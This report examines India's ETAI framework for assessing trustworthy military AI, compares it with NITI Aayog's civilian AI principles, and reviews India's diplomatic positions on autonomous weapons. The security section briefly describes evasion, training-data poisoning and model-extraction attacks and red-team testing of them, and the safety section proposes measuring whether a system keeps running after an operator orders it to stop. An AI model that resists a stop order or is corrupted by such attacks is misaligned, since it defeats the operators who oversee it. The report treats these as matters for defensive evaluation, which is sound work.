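# India's ETAI framework for trustworthy military AI

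## What the ETAI framework is and how it works

The Evaluating Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ETAI) framework is a set of five principles and supporting criteria for judging whether a military AI system is trustworthy. It comes from the Defence Research and Development Organisation (DRDO), the research arm of India's Ministry of Defence. General Anil Chauhan, the Chief of Defence Staff and India's most senior military officer, launched the framework in New Delhi on 17 October 2024 with the DRDO chairman, Samir V. Kamat. A companion document, the ETAI guidelines, sets out measures for developers to take while building a system so that it meets the criteria.

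Nearly all public information about the two documents comes from the ministry's one-page launch statement, which DRDO (2024) reprinted in its press digest. The government's AI portal, IndiaAI, restated it almost word for word, and press coverage such as The Week's *Defence ops to get smarter* added nothing of substance. The full framework and guidelines do not appear to be public. The names of the principles and the general design are therefore well established, but the wording of the criteria is unknown.

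At the launch, Chauhan argued that recent wars had shown how far AI is changing combat, and that military AI must work as intended and withstand enemy attack. Kamat called reliability and robustness essential for preventing mission failures and unintended consequences. Suma Varughese, the director general in charge of DRDO's electronics and computing laboratories, described ETAI as a risk-based assessment framework developed specifically for defence. She added that its principles, criteria and measures apply equally to other sectors, which suggests that much of the content concerns the general quality of AI systems.

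Two other bodies share responsibility for military AI in India. The Defence AI Council gives the armed forces strategic guidance on adopting AI, and the Defence AI Project Agency helps them put it into practice. *Indian Defence Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Gowri, 2025) treats both as the institutional base for ETAI, but neither appears in the launch statement. In that statement, Varughese gave DRDO "a key role" in implementing the framework.

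### Who wrote it

In the official statement issued on the day of the launch, Chauhan congratulates the Scientific Analysis Group, a laboratory in Delhi, for developing the ETAI framework. Some later accounts credit the Centre for Artificial Intelligence and Robotics, DRDO's AI laboratory in Bengaluru, but the official launch statement should outweigh them. It is unclear from the statement whether the Scientific Analysis Group also wrote the guidelines.

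The mix-up is easy to understand. DRDO lists both laboratories in the same technology cluster, the one Varughese headed, and DRDO's *Micro Electronic Devices, Computational Systems & Cyber Security (MCC)* includes AI, robotics, cryptology and cyber security among the cluster's subjects. The Bengaluru centre also does evaluation work. According to DRDO's *Development of Tools for Data Assessment, Active Learning & Believability for Visual Data*, it mentors a Pune company on a project separate from ETAI, building software to check training data and validate AI models for the armed services.

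The Scientific Analysis Group is a security laboratory. DRDO's *Scientific Analysis Group (SAG)* gives its field as cryptology and information security, and its mission includes building tools to analyse security and IT products. The group also works on machine learning. DRDO (2024) reported in its December newsletter that the group had signed a five-year agreement with the National Institute of Technology in Delhi covering subjects that include network security, AI and cryptology. People who look for weaknesses in other people's systems would probably write a framework that takes hostile attack seriously, and Chauhan's remarks fit that expectation, though outsiders cannot confirm it without the framework's text.

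In a February 2026 interview with the news agency ANI, carried by Asianet Newsable, another DRDO director general, Chandrika Kaushik, said the organisation had developed two frameworks. She described ETAI as the one that builds resilience into AI-enabled systems, and the other as guidelines for validating and verifying AI solutions. It is unclear from her reported words whether the second framework is a separate document or the ETAI guidelines described differently.

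### From principle to assessment

The five principles are reliability and robustness, safety and security, transparency, fairness, and privacy. Under these principles, the framework defines "a comprehensive set of criteria", according to the launch statement. These are the conditions a system must meet to be considered robust or fair, for example. The guidelines give developers specific measures for the AI pipeline, which runs from collecting and labelling data to training, testing, fielding and updating a model. An evaluator then assesses the system against the criteria.

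For example, suppose the army wants software that finds vehicles in drone footage. Under reliability and robustness, a criterion might require the software to find a minimum share of vehicles in rain, dust and haze. The matching measure would be for developers to collect and label footage shot in such weather before training begins. The evaluator would then test the trained model on bad-weather footage the developers had never seen and compare the result with the minimum.

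A public example of this level of detail has to come from outside India. The European Defence Agency, which supports military cooperation among European Union states, published a white paper, *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence (TAID)*, in May 2025, seven months after the Indian launch. It has two long annexes. One defines the properties of trustworthy military AI and, where possible, gives metrics for them. The other goes through the stages of development and gives, for each risk, the likely damage, the properties to measure and the remedies. The annexes are only an illustration here, and their definitions should not be taken as ETAI's.

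One entry in the risk annex covers the case where a model's data do not resemble the real world, for instance because the test images and the battlefield differ in climate or daylight. Such a model performs poorly in the field and behaves unpredictably in unusual cases. To remedy this, developers collect images under varied light and sensor positions, fill gaps with synthetic data, test the model on deliberately blurred or darkened images, and retrain it where it fails. Once in service, the system should also detect inputs unlike anything in its training data. If the ETAI guidelines resemble other documents of their kind, they contain similar entries.

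### What "risk-based" means

In a risk-based assessment, evaluators check a system more thoroughly the more likely it is to fail and the more harm a failure could do. A light check may be enough for software that forecasts demand for spare parts, because its errors waste money. Software that picks out targets can get people killed, so the same error rate calls for heavier testing, a stricter pass mark, or not fielding the system at all.

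The European agency would also have risk levels reflect how much a system does without a person. For weapons it lists five levels of autonomy, borrowed from the scholars Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini:

| Level | Who selects the target | Who decides on the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person | A person |
| 2 | A person, from the program's suggestions | A person |
| 3 | The program | A person, who must approve before the attack |
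| 4 | The program | The program, while a person supervises and can abort |
| 5 | The program | The program, with no further human involvement |

Level 3 corresponds to what military writers call a human in the loop, where the machine acts only after a person approves. Level 4 corresponds to a human on the loop, where the machine acts and a person can intervene. An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and attack targets with little or no further human action, which fits levels 4 and 5. The usual term in official texts is "lethal autonomous weapon system".

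Not everyone uses these terms the same way. In Gowri's account, a human in the loop supplies training data, validates outputs and gives feedback throughout a system's life, which is a wider role than approving an attack. Gowri also presents the terms as stages of adoption, starting with close human involvement, moving to supervision as accuracy improves, and ending with full automation and minimal intervention. The source for that sequence is a trade article on automated data governance, where errors do far less harm than in weapons, and the public summaries of ETAI contain no such stages.

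Those summaries leave out most of the detail needed to understand what "risk-based" means in practice. They give no risk tiers, so a reader cannot tell whether a translation tool would go through the same assessment as a loitering munition (a drone that circles until it finds something to strike). They also give no thresholds, which the European Defence Agency says are hard to set because loose metrics make a system unsafe and overly strict ones make it inefficient. The agency proposes adapting the metrics to the system's use, which requires a written definition of that use.

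The launch statement also does not specify whether the "evaluators" it mentions belong to the developing laboratory, another part of DRDO, the armed forces or an organisation outside government. DRDO builds many of the systems that the framework would cover, wrote the criteria, and expects to help carry them out. If one DRDO laboratory assesses another's work, the independence of the result depends on internal arrangements that the ministry has not described. The timing of evaluations is also unclear, and a check made after delivery would mostly document a bad system rather than prevent its purchase.

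### What a test could measure

Reliability and robustness are the easiest of the principles to quantify. The European Defence Agency defines reliability as consistent intended behaviour and results, and would evaluate it with several tests. Testers measure performance on data like the training data, and then on data that differ somewhat, such as the same valley in another season. They check whether the system detects wholly unfamiliar inputs, such as a vehicle type missing from its training set. They also check calibration, which is how well the system's stated confidence matches its accuracy. When a well-calibrated classifier labels objects with 90% confidence, about 90% of those labels should be correct. Finally, they test the system on inputs that an adversary has altered. The agency defines robustness as the ability to maintain the intended level of performance under any circumstances.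 No test can cover every circumstance, so a robustness score reflects only the circumstances that testers thought to include.

Safety and security require two kinds of test. For safety, the European Defence Agency considers risks to people, equipment and the environment from malfunction, human error or bad design. Cases that are both rare and dangerous are difficult because developers have little data on them for training or testing, so the agency suggests simulating them. A tester could also measure how long a system keeps running after an operator orders it to stop.

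On security, the same annex describes three types of attack. In an evasion attack, the enemy makes changes to an input that are too small for a person to notice but cause the model to misread it. Poisoning corrupts the training data or the model's logic before the system is fielded. In an oracle attack, the enemy sends the model many queries to copy it or extract information about its training data. A red team, meaning testers who play the enemy, could try each attack and report how far the detection rate falls. The agency warns that no single defence works against every attack and that defences can reduce a model's ordinary performance. A developer may therefore have to accept lower accuracy in normal conditions to preserve more of it under attack, and an evaluator needs both figures to judge that trade-off.

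The European Defence Agency calculates availability, a security property, as the mean time to failure divided by the sum of that time and the mean time to recovery. A system that runs for 190 hours between failures and takes 10 hours to restore is available 95% of the time. To check integrity, another security property, engineers can compute a digital fingerprint of the trained model and confirm before each use that it still matches, since any tampering changes the fingerprint.

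Transparency is harder to score. The agency defines it as giving the people concerned appropriate information about a system, including its goals, known limitations, training data and level of automation. Its proposed metric is closer to a checklist of whether documentation exists, whether the system explains its outputs and whether the developers disclose their data sources. The agency takes these factors from a company blog, which suggests that the measurement is still unsettled. It proposes assessing explainability, a related property, by checking how well an explanation answers a fixed set of questions. A military evaluator could go further by giving operators a mix of right and wrong outputs, with the system's explanations attached, to see whether the explanations help them catch the wrong ones.

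The European Defence Agency's definition of bias helps show why fairness is useful in a military framework, even though an army treats its enemy and its own side differently. The agency defines bias as a systematic difference in the treatment of certain objects, people or groups compared with others. For example, a vehicle classifier trained on footage in which pickup trucks nearly always carried fighters would raise more false alarms in farming districts, where pickups are common and harmless. A tester could find this bias by comparing false alarm rates across districts and vehicle types. One response the agency allows is to accept a known bias and publish the training data so that others can take it into account. Secret imagery can rarely be published, so the military would have to rely on internal testing instead.

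The European list of properties has no separate entry for privacy. The closest is confidentiality, which means keeping information from people without authority to see it. Military AI may learn from soldiers' medical records, intercepted calls or surveillance footage of civilians, and a trained model can leak traces of this data. To test for leaks, an evaluator could take a set of records, half of them from the training data, and have an attacker query the model and guess which records it was trained on. Blind guessing would be right about 50% of the time, so a success rate well above that shows that the model leaks.

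### A worked example

In an example with invented numbers, an image classifier scans 1,000 vehicles on a road, 10 of which are military. In clear weather, it detects 95% of military vehicles and wrongly flags 2% of civilian ones. In bad weather, its detection rate drops to 80% and its false alarm rate rises to 5%.

| | Clear weather | Bad weather |
|---|---|---|
| Military vehicles flagged, out of 10 | 9.5 | 8 |
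| Civilian vehicles flagged, out of 990 | 19.8 | 49.5 |
| All vehicles flagged | about 29 | about 58 |
| Share of flagged vehicles that are military | 32% | 14% |
| Share of all vehicles classified correctly | 98% | 95% |

Even in clear weather, about two in three flags fall on civilian vehicles. The classifier is fairly good, but civilian vehicles outnumber military ones by 99 to 1, so wrongly flagging a small percentage of them produces more flags than correctly flagging a large percentage of the military ones. Precision, the share of flags that are correct, is *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*), where *p* is the share of military vehicles on the road, *d* is the detection rate and *f* is the false alarm rate. In bad weather both rates worsen, and precision falls to about one in seven.

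Overall accuracy, in the last row of the table, shows almost none of this. It falls only from 98% to 95%, and a program that never flagged anything would score 99%, because 990 of the 1,000 vehicles are civilian. For this reason, the European Defence Agency advises against relying on accuracy alone when one class is rare. It recommends the F1 score, which combines precision with the detection rate (also called recall) and runs from 0 to 1. The classifier scores about 0.48 in clear weather and 0.24 in bad weather, while the program that flags nothing scores 0.

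The make-up of the test set matters as much as the weather. Developers often test on balanced data to get enough examples of each class. In clear weather, this classifier would correctly flag 475 of 500 military vehicles and wrongly flag 10 of 500 civilian ones, a precision of 98%. On the road, the same software in the same weather has a precision of 32%. Both figures are true, but a test report that gives only the first would badly mislead a commander. Averaging over conditions can mislead in a similar way. A test with half its images from each kind of weather would yield a detection rate of 87.5%, which is not the classifier's actual rate in either.

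The result also depends on how the system takes its pictures. The European Defence Agency points out that one misread frame may do little harm in a video but can be decisive if there is only one photograph. The classifier could look at three frames of each vehicle and flag it only if at least two look military. If errors in the three frames were independent, the clear-weather false alarm rate would fall from 2% to about 0.12%, and roughly nine flags in ten would be correct. But fog that spoils one frame usually spoils the next, so the real gain would be smaller, and measuring it would require a test in fog.

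Conditions also keep changing after the test. Vehicles get new paint, the enemy changes its camouflage, and a model's performance declines as conditions diverge from its training data, which engineers call data drift. The European annex recommends monitoring the model in service and retraining it on fresh data, which means testing it again.

A pass mark for this classifier would therefore have to specify the test conditions as well as a percentage. For nine in ten flags to be correct on this road, using single images and keeping the 95% detection rate, the developers would have to cut the false alarm rate from 2% to about 0.1%. The public summaries of ETAI contain no such figure, and do not specify the weather, terrain or mix of vehicles in which a system would have to reach it.

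## How it compares with India's civilian AI principles

India's main civilian texts on responsible AI come from NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank. They predate the ETAI framework and, unlike it, are fully public. For the ETAI framework, only the names of its five principles and a short description are available to compare with the full civilian definitions.

### What the civilian papers are for

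The first of them, NITI Aayog's *National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, is a discussion paper from June 2018. The finance minister had asked for a national AI programme in that year's budget speech, and NITI Aayog responded with proposals on research, training and adoption, leaving costs and execution to later consultation. It concentrated on healthcare, agriculture, education, smart cities and transport, where it thought private investment alone would not bring the social results it wanted. Defence is not one of these sectors, though it comes up in the strategy's survey of other countries, which includes a figure of $2.4 billion for the US Department of Defense's AI-related spending in 2017. *NITI Aayog Discussion Paper*, a response from the Centre for Internet and Society, an Indian research organisation, called the omission worrying because India was then chairing the United Nations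 expert group on autonomous weapons.

NITI Aayog published the principles in February 2021 in its *Approach Document for India Part 1*. It based them on the Constitution, chiefly on the fundamental rights to equality before the law (Article 14), freedom from discrimination (Articles 15 and 16), and life and liberty (Article 21), which the Supreme Court reads as including privacy. It also cited Article 38, which directs the state to reduce inequality. These articles rest on what the court calls constitutional morality, the idea that the Constitution's values prevail over majority opinion when the two conflict. A principle such as non-discrimination is therefore meant to apply to software a duty the state already owes to people.

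Six months later, in the second part of the series, *Approach Document for India*, Satish and Syal (2021) explained how to put the principles into practice. They recommended regulating AI in proportion to its risk, with self-regulation for low-risk systems and stricter scrutiny for those that could violate fundamental rights. They also wanted the government to require responsible AI practices in high-risk uses and in its own purchasing, and proposed an independent Council for Ethics and Technology to advise ministries and regulators.

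Neither 2021 paper has a section on defence, and neither exempts it. The closest they come to a military provision is a seat on the proposed council for a national security expert, one of ten kinds of member. Read literally, the recommendation on government purchasing would also cover the army's purchases, but the papers were probably written without weapons in mind. Their cases concern welfare, health insurance, credit, hiring and policing, and the public bodies that NITI Aayog thanks by name are civilian ones, such as the electronics ministry, the central bank and the National Health Authority.

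### Seven principles beside five

The matches below rest on NITI Aayog's definitions and on ETAI's headings alone.

| NITI Aayog (2021) | Nearest ETAI principle (2024) | How they relate |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and reliability | Reliability and robustness; safety and security | ETAI divides it between two headings |
| Equality | Fairness | Merged with the next row |
| Inclusivity and non-discrimination | Fairness | Merged with the row above |
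| Privacy and security | Privacy; safety and security | ETAI separates the two ideas |
| Transparency | Transparency | Same name |
| Accountability | None named | No counterpart in the published list |
| Protection and reinforcement of positive human values | None named | No counterpart in the published list |

Some of the principles match less closely than their names suggest. "Security" in the civilian principle means protecting the data used to train a system and limiting who can see it. The principle does not mention hostile attacks on models, although NITI Aayog knew about them. Its discussion of risks includes an experiment in which researchers added faint noise to a photograph of a panda, and a classifier that had been 57.7% confident the image showed a panda became 99.3% confident it showed a gibbon. "Robustness" is half of ETAI's first principle but does not appear in the name of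 any of the seven civilian principles.

The meaning of fairness may also have narrowed. Under the civilian principles, AI should not deepen divisions of religion, race, caste or sex, or unfairly exclude people from services. A military evaluator could meet a fairness criterion by checking that error rates are even across terrain and vehicle types, which is useful but much less than NITI Aayog had in mind.

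The larger gap is accountability, which ETAI's published list doesn't include as a heading. Under the civilian principle, everyone who designs, builds or deploys a system is responsible for their actions. They should assess its likely effects on people, arrange audits (by outsiders if necessary) and give those harmed a way to complain. ETAI's criteria could still cover some of this under transparency, for example by requiring records of who approved a model. DRDO may also have thought the subject unnecessary, because armed forces already have a chain of command and their own law to assign blame. Both explanations are guesses, because the ministry hasn't published the text.

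The missing principle on human values is easier to explain. NITI Aayog defines it in one sentence, as promoting positive human values and not disturbing social harmony, and it is hard to see what an engineer would measure. Leaving it out makes sense for a framework meant to produce assessments. But without it, none of the five names would lead an evaluator to consider whether a task should go to a machine at all, however well the machine performs it.

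### Rights on one side, missions on the other

NITI Aayog starts with the citizens who are subject to an AI system's decisions. It defines the system's direct impact as what happens to them, and derives the duties of the system's builders from that. In DRDO's launch statement, the dangers are mission failure, unintended consequences and attack by an adversary. "Unintended consequences" could include harm to civilians, but the officials did not say so explicitly.

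The two starting points often lead to similar engineering. A detector that mistakes tractors for armoured vehicles wastes ammunition and kills farmers, so a commander and a farmer both want it fixed. Their priorities differ when an error barely affects the mission. An army may tolerate a high rate of false alarms at a checkpoint because a soldier loses only a few minutes on each, but a man stopped every day for a year loses a good deal. Under Part 1, that would count against the system, but it is unknown whether it would under ETAI.

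### Resemblance or descent

Varughese said at the launch that ETAI applies equally to other sectors. That remark is about where the framework could be used and isn't evidence of where it came from. DRDO's statement mentions neither NITI Aayog nor its papers. The published ETAI framework could not have influenced the published civilian papers, which came out more than three years earlier.

A simpler explanation for the overlap is that DRDO's scientists could have drawn on the same sources as NITI Aayog. Fairness, transparency, privacy and safety appear in most lists of AI principles, and NITI Aayog surveyed the European Union's seven requirements for trustworthy AI, along with Singaporean and American texts, before writing its own principles. On present evidence, the two sets are similar but neither derives from the other, though a borrowed definition or a citation in the full ETAI text would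 change that conclusion.

### A person wrongly identified

Suppose facial recognition software matches a shopkeeper to a photograph of a wanted man. The police might be using the software and arrest the shopkeeper, or soldiers at a checkpoint might detain him using a military system that has passed an ETAI assessment.

The shopkeeper first needs to know why. NITI Aayog says people affected by a decision may need an explanation, and wants it to be one they can understand. It notes that without an explanation, a person has trouble finding grounds for a challenge in court. Satish and Syal add that Indian law already requires judges and administrative authorities to give reasons, and they expect that automating such functions would require explainable AI. However, NITI Aayog's transparency principle opens a system to outside scrutiny only "to the extent possible", and the police could argue that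 very little is possible. ETAI also has a transparency principle, but DRDO describes its users as developers and evaluators. An explanation written for them might help a soldier question the match without ever being given to the man at the checkpoint.

It can also be hard to say who is responsible for the mistake, because the camera's maker, the software company, whoever compiled the photographs and the officer who trusted the match all contributed. NITI Aayog calls this the problem of many hands and illustrates it with the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018. Investigators found that the system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian, that the safety driver was looking at a phone, and that managers rarely checked on their drivers. To prevent such confusion, NITI Aayog advises agencies to specify each party's role in the purchase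 documents, including who may alter the system.

The civilian papers' liability proposals protect injured people less than their language of rights suggests. In 2018 NITI Aayog suggested a negligence test instead of strict liability, which makes a manufacturer pay regardless of fault. It also suggested safe harbours to protect developers who had taken proper steps to design, test and monitor a product, and limiting each party's payment to its own share of the damage. An injured person would then have to prove carelessness, and a conscientious software company might owe them nothing. The published ETAI material has no rule on liability and does not identify who would answer to an injured person.

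ETAI and the civilian principles differ most on redress. NITI Aayog wrote that a wrong identification in a criminal case could deprive someone of their fundamental rights, and called for a way to object whenever the government uses AI for critical services. It said complaints should be affordable, ideally free, and that a human should be able to step in where the potential harm is high. India's public health insurance scheme shows how this can work. When its software flags a suspicious claim, the patient's treatment continues and only the hospital's payment waits while state investigators look into the case.

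Holding the shopkeeper briefly while an officer compares photographs would follow the same logic, and nothing in ETAI prevents it. But the published principles mention no complaint procedure, compensation or human review. As far as the public can tell, ETAI protects him only before an error occurs. Good testing should make false matches rarer, and a test for bias might reveal that the software fails more often on people from his region. If he is falsely matched anyway, he has to rely on military inquiries and the courts. If a weapon had acted on the match and killed him, a complaint procedure could at best compensate his family.

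### What has changed since 2021

Leadership on civilian AI policy has since moved from NITI Aayog to the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology, a change that the Observer Research Foundation's *Pivotal regulatory considerations for AIforAll* described as already under way. The ministry published the India AI Governance Guidelines in November 2025. According to *Responsible AI Policy*, a page from CeRAI, the responsible AI centre at IIT Madras, the computer scientist Balaraman Ravindran and his team contributed to both 2021 papers, and Ravindran later chaired the committee that drafted the 2025 guidelines.

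The guidelines have seven principles: trust; people first; innovation over restraint; fairness and equity; accountability; understandability by design; and safety, resilience and sustainability. Accountability therefore remains a civilian principle. The guidelines favour existing laws and voluntary measures over a new AI statute, and propose grading liability by a party's role, the level of risk and how much care the party took. Their practical advice is addressed to industry and regulators. They treat national security as something AI can put at risk, which is a separate matter from rules for the armed forces' own systems.

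In 2021 NITI Aayog could cite only a draft data protection bill and older rules for companies, but Parliament passed the Digital Personal Data Protection Act in 2023. Section 17 lets the central government exempt any state body from the whole Act by notification, on grounds that include the security of the state and public order. The military is not exempt automatically, but the government can exempt it this way. A separate clause removes most duties, and people's rights to see and correct their data, when an organisation processes data to prevent or investigate crime. The shopkeeper could therefore have no right under the Act to have his photograph removed from the wrong file, whether the police or the army holds it. Even where the Act applies in full, fines go to the government and not to the person harmed. For an exempted military body, ETAI's privacy principle might be one of the few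 written privacy standards left, so its unpublished criteria matter more than they first appear to.

### Which of these texts bind anyone

The Constitution binds every arm of the state, including the army, and a person in the shopkeeper's position can petition a High Court over a violation of Article 21. It is legally less clear whether this helps someone whom an Indian system misidentifies across the border, and NITI Aayog's papers do not address the question. The data protection act is also binding, within its exemptions, but most of its duties begin only in May 2027 under the timetable the government notified in November 2025.

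The other documents discussed here are all advisory. The 2018 strategy is a discussion paper, the 2021 papers make recommendations, and the 2025 guidelines are voluntary. JSA, an Indian law firm that also compares ETAI's five principles with NITI Aayog's seven, says the lack of legal enforceability is an obstacle to putting such policies into practice. Gowri likewise says that military AI governance depends on the internal practice of defence organisations, with no statutory penalty for ignoring it.

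The defence ministry could make the ETAI criteria binding on its suppliers without an act of Parliament, by requiring a successful ETAI assessment in its purchase contracts. Gowri notes that the Defence Acquisition Procedure, the ministry's rulebook for buying equipment, has explicitly covered AI projects since a revision in April 2024, six months before the ETAI launch. The launch statement does not require purchase contracts to include an assessment.

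## India's rules and positions on autonomous weapons

India does not appear to have a law specifically on autonomous weapons. The nearest thing to a national rule is a military AI policy from the Integrated Defence Staff, the joint headquarters of the army, navy and air force. At the United Nations, India's diplomats have described their views on autonomous targeting in far more detail than the armed forces have in public.

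### The 2026 military AI policy

The policy formally embraces lethal autonomous weapon systems, according to *Killer robots, drone swarms, cyberwarfare* (Pubby, 2026), published in the Economic Times on 17 March. It lists them with drone swarms, AI-powered cyber operations and predictive battlefield analytics as key capabilities for future wars. It also calls for close work with industry and universities, and for the armed forces to retain "meaningful human oversight".

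Neither the policy nor any definition of that oversight appears to be public. The phrase could mean a human in the loop, a human on the loop, or only that people set the weapon's limits before launch. Requiring a human in the loop is hard to reconcile with endorsing autonomous weapons, so either the policy accepts less strict oversight for at least some weapons, or its drafters use the word "autonomous" loosely.

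Bose, a research intern at the consultancy Security Risks Asia, reviewed *Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*, a policy paper from the same headquarters that is probably the same document. Bose credits the paper with stressing human oversight, accountability and humanitarian norms, but found few details on timelines, budgets or performance measures. Bose also wanted a deeper discussion of humanitarian law and of how an autonomous weapon might escalate a conflict. The review does not mention ETAI, so it remains unknown whether the policy requires an ETAI assessment.

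Headquarters Integrated Defence Staff's earlier *Primer on Artificial Intelligence for Armed Forces* (2020) drew partly on a NITI Aayog discussion paper, presumably the 2018 strategy that left defence out of its priority sectors.

### Shinghal's four principles

In two talks at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Lieutenant General Vipul Shinghal (also spelled Singhal in the press), a deputy chief of the army staff, made four points about what human control should involve.

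The first was that some decisions must always remain human. According to a news agency report of the earlier talk, carried in Rediff's *AI in Defence*, Shinghal wanted India to institutionalise human control "not as a slogan, but as law". The law would sort military functions into those that AI may assist, those on which it may make recommendations, and those that only people may decide. He did not say which group the decision to attack belongs in, though a story he told in the second talk suggests the last.

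In that story, from the transcript in Digital Watch's *Building Trusted AI at Scale Cities Startups & Digital Sovereignty* (2026), a machine recommends an immediate strike with high confidence. The commander has only seconds, but pauses to ask what information the machine lacks. A civilian evacuation had begun minutes earlier and was not yet in the data, so the system had misidentified the civilians as enemy troops. The commander delays the strike and still completes the mission. Shinghal also worried about the opposite case, where a commander follows a 90% accurate recommendation that turns out to be wrong and uses the machine as a "moral buffer".

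Shinghal's second principle was to treat AI-enabled systems as weapons, not software, because their purpose is to cause harm. They should therefore go through the same certification and hostile testing as other weapons, in contested field conditions. He warned that a model trained on clear satellite images in a laboratory would fail when exposed to mud, smoke and deception.

Gowri notes that the Defence Acquisition Procedure, India's rules for military purchases, puts AI projects in its chapter on software-intensive information and communication technology, including projects whose main deliverable is AI output. A target recognition program bought on its own would seem to fall under that chapter. A missile that contains AI would presumably still go through the process for missiles. It is less clear which process would apply to a software update that let an existing drone pick its own targets.

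The other two principles concern users. Commanders must know what data a system uses and how its developers trained it, so that the "black box" becomes a "glass box". They and their staff need training to fight with such systems. Shinghal's principles are a senior officer's views and are not binding. His call for a law suggests that the army does not think it has one yet.

### The ministry's pilot study

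The defence ministry had been looking into autonomous weapons for more than a year before the policy appeared. In January 2025, officials described a pilot study that the ministry had commissioned and carried out with the Manohar Parrikar Institute for Defence Studies and Analyses (MP-IDSA), a think tank it funds. The Hindu's *MoD study on AI-powered weapons highlights gap between India's aspirations and capabilities* reported that the study found great potential in the weapons and raised questions about control, accountability and ethical use. The study's main practical finding was a gap between what India wants and what its defence industry can build.

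Samir Kumar Sinha, then the ministry's head of acquisition, said developing military AI would preserve India's strategic autonomy, give the country a real say in international rules, and prepare its forces for wars in which others use such systems. He said Indian manufacturers were still at an early stage and that foreign export controls on AI components made progress harder.

He was speaking at a three-day seminar held by the defence and foreign ministries. The concept note in MP-IDSA's *India's Approach to AI in Military Domain & Emerging Technologies* (2025) promised a road map for integrating autonomous weapons into India's defence framework, which suggests that the organisers were already thinking about how to adopt them. One panel included a DRDO talk on the ETAI framework and another on where in a system's life cycle humans should have control. The last day was open only to government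 officials, who discussed what should determine India's position. The study does not appear to be public.

### What India would ban

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2013 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. An expert group has led the work since 2016, and India chaired it in 2017 and 2018.

India's *Emerging Technologies in the area of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025), a working paper for the group, supports banning the use of fully autonomous weapons that cannot comply with international humanitarian law. Such a ban would add little to existing law, which already forbids attacks with a weapon that cannot tell soldiers from civilians. Fully autonomous weapons that could comply would remain legal, and each state would regulate their use under its own policies.

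India also defines full autonomy narrowly, as a machine identifying, selecting and attacking a target without a person in or on the loop. India's *Statements/Interventions during the First Session of GGE on LAWS* (2025) excludes any weapon with a human role in even one of those three functions. The working paper would also limit the rules to weapons designed for use against people, and exclude uncrewed vehicles. These tests give the following results for four imaginary weapons.

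| Weapon | Would India's proposed rules cover it? |
|---|---|
| A munition that suggests targets and waits for approval | No, because a person is in the loop |
| A munition that chooses and attacks targets while a supervisor can abort | No, because a person is on the loop |
| A munition that hunts tanks without supervision | Probably not, because its intended targets are vehicles |
| A munition that hunts soldiers without supervision | Yes, but India would ban its use only if it could not comply with humanitarian law |

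The second munition is an autonomous weapon by the usual definition. The working paper is less definite about it than the earlier statement was. It exempts supervised weapons already in use and allows for regulation of new ones.

India has also resisted language about human control. In March 2025, its delegation asked the group to delete "human control" from the draft text and keep only "human judgement", arguing that states had not agreed on the term "human control" and that software can also exercise control. The draft later combined both terms as "context-appropriate" human judgement and control. In September, India (2025) said that this wording does not imply continuous human involvement while a weapon operates. It held that earlier decisions in design, programming and mission planning should be able to satisfy the requirement, but was willing to discuss this further.

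On that reading, engineers could program a munition to attack one type of vehicle, an officer could choose the area and the hour, and the munition could then select each vehicle itself. The practical argument for this is that an enemy can jam the link between a weapon and its operator, and a rule requiring constant contact would then make many weapons useless. But Shinghal's commander could not have made the right decision at the design or planning stage, because the evacuation had not begun. No public source shows whether the armed forces interpret "meaningful human oversight" as the diplomats interpret human judgement. If they do, the 2026 policy would allow autonomous targeting.

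### Why India prefers a declaration to a treaty

*India's Normative Stance on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Bharadwaj and Bhatt, 2024) reports India's argument that humanitarian law already covers autonomous weapons because it regulates the effects of weapons, whatever technology they use. For example, the convention bans blinding laser weapons but not other military lasers. India also considers a binding treaty premature while states cannot agree on what an autonomous weapon is. It cites the convention on terrorism it proposed in 1996, which has stalled because states never agreed on a definition of terrorism. For now, India prefers a voluntary political declaration based on the eleven guiding principles that the expert group adopted in 2019. States would carry out the declaration through national policies.

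The laser example is weaker support than it looks. States decided that general humanitarian law was not enough for blinding lasers, and in 1995, before armies had used such weapons widely, they adopted a specific ban under the convention. India considers this kind of early, binding rule premature for autonomous weapons.

India's security argument is stronger. At the January 2025 seminar, the senior diplomat Tanmaya Lal cited the region's history of armed conflict and cross-border terrorism, and India's two nuclear-armed neighbours, one of them a leader in AI. Pradhan (2025) adds in *India and the Global LAWS Debates* that China is pursuing "intelligentised" warfare, which builds autonomy into weapons, and argues that India cannot accept a legal framework that favours more technologically advanced states. India stayed out of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty because it saw the treaty as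 discriminatory, and out of the Ottawa Convention on landmines because of its border with Pakistan.

This worry is reasonable because a ban would be hard to verify. An inspector cannot tell from looking at a drone whether its software requires human approval, and an update could change that overnight. India might obey a ban that China secretly broke, and find out only in a war. Pradhan lists China and Pakistan among about 30 states that have voiced support for a complete ban, but those statements are weak evidence of what either army would field.

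Pradhan suggests that India joined the chemical and biological weapons conventions because their bans are universal and verified, but the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspection system, so India has already accepted at least one ban that it cannot verify. Having nuclear-armed neighbours also makes mistakes more dangerous, since a machine that attacked the wrong Pakistani or Chinese unit could start a crisis that neither government wanted. Shinghal himself warned that autonomy without restraint would undermine strategic stability. The threat from China and Pakistan gives India good reason to develop these weapons and learn to defend against them, but less reason to use them without supervision.

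### Votes and voluntary declarations

In December 2023, India voted against a General Assembly resolution that asked the UN Secretary-General to collect states' views on autonomous weapons, arguing that it would duplicate the expert group's work. Other countries also feared that parallel talks would fragment the debate, according to Carnegie Endowment (2024). But the Secretary-General and the Red Cross had grown so impatient with the group that they called for a treaty by 2026.

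By November 2025, India had changed its vote and supported that year's resolution in the First Committee, the General Assembly's disarmament committee. It thanked the sponsors for accommodating its concerns but still called the convention the appropriate forum (India, 2025), so it may have changed its vote more because of the new wording than because of any new view of a treaty.

India prefers voluntary declarations, but it does not appear to have endorsed the documents from the summits on Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain (REAIM) or the American political declaration of 2023, which Pradhan says 58 countries have signed. DICS, an Indian exam-coaching institute, calls the country's approach "strategic abstention" in the title of *Military AI Governance*. One likely reason is that India wants a declaration to come from the convention, where members decide by consensus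 and India can block wording it dislikes.

### The duty to review new weapons

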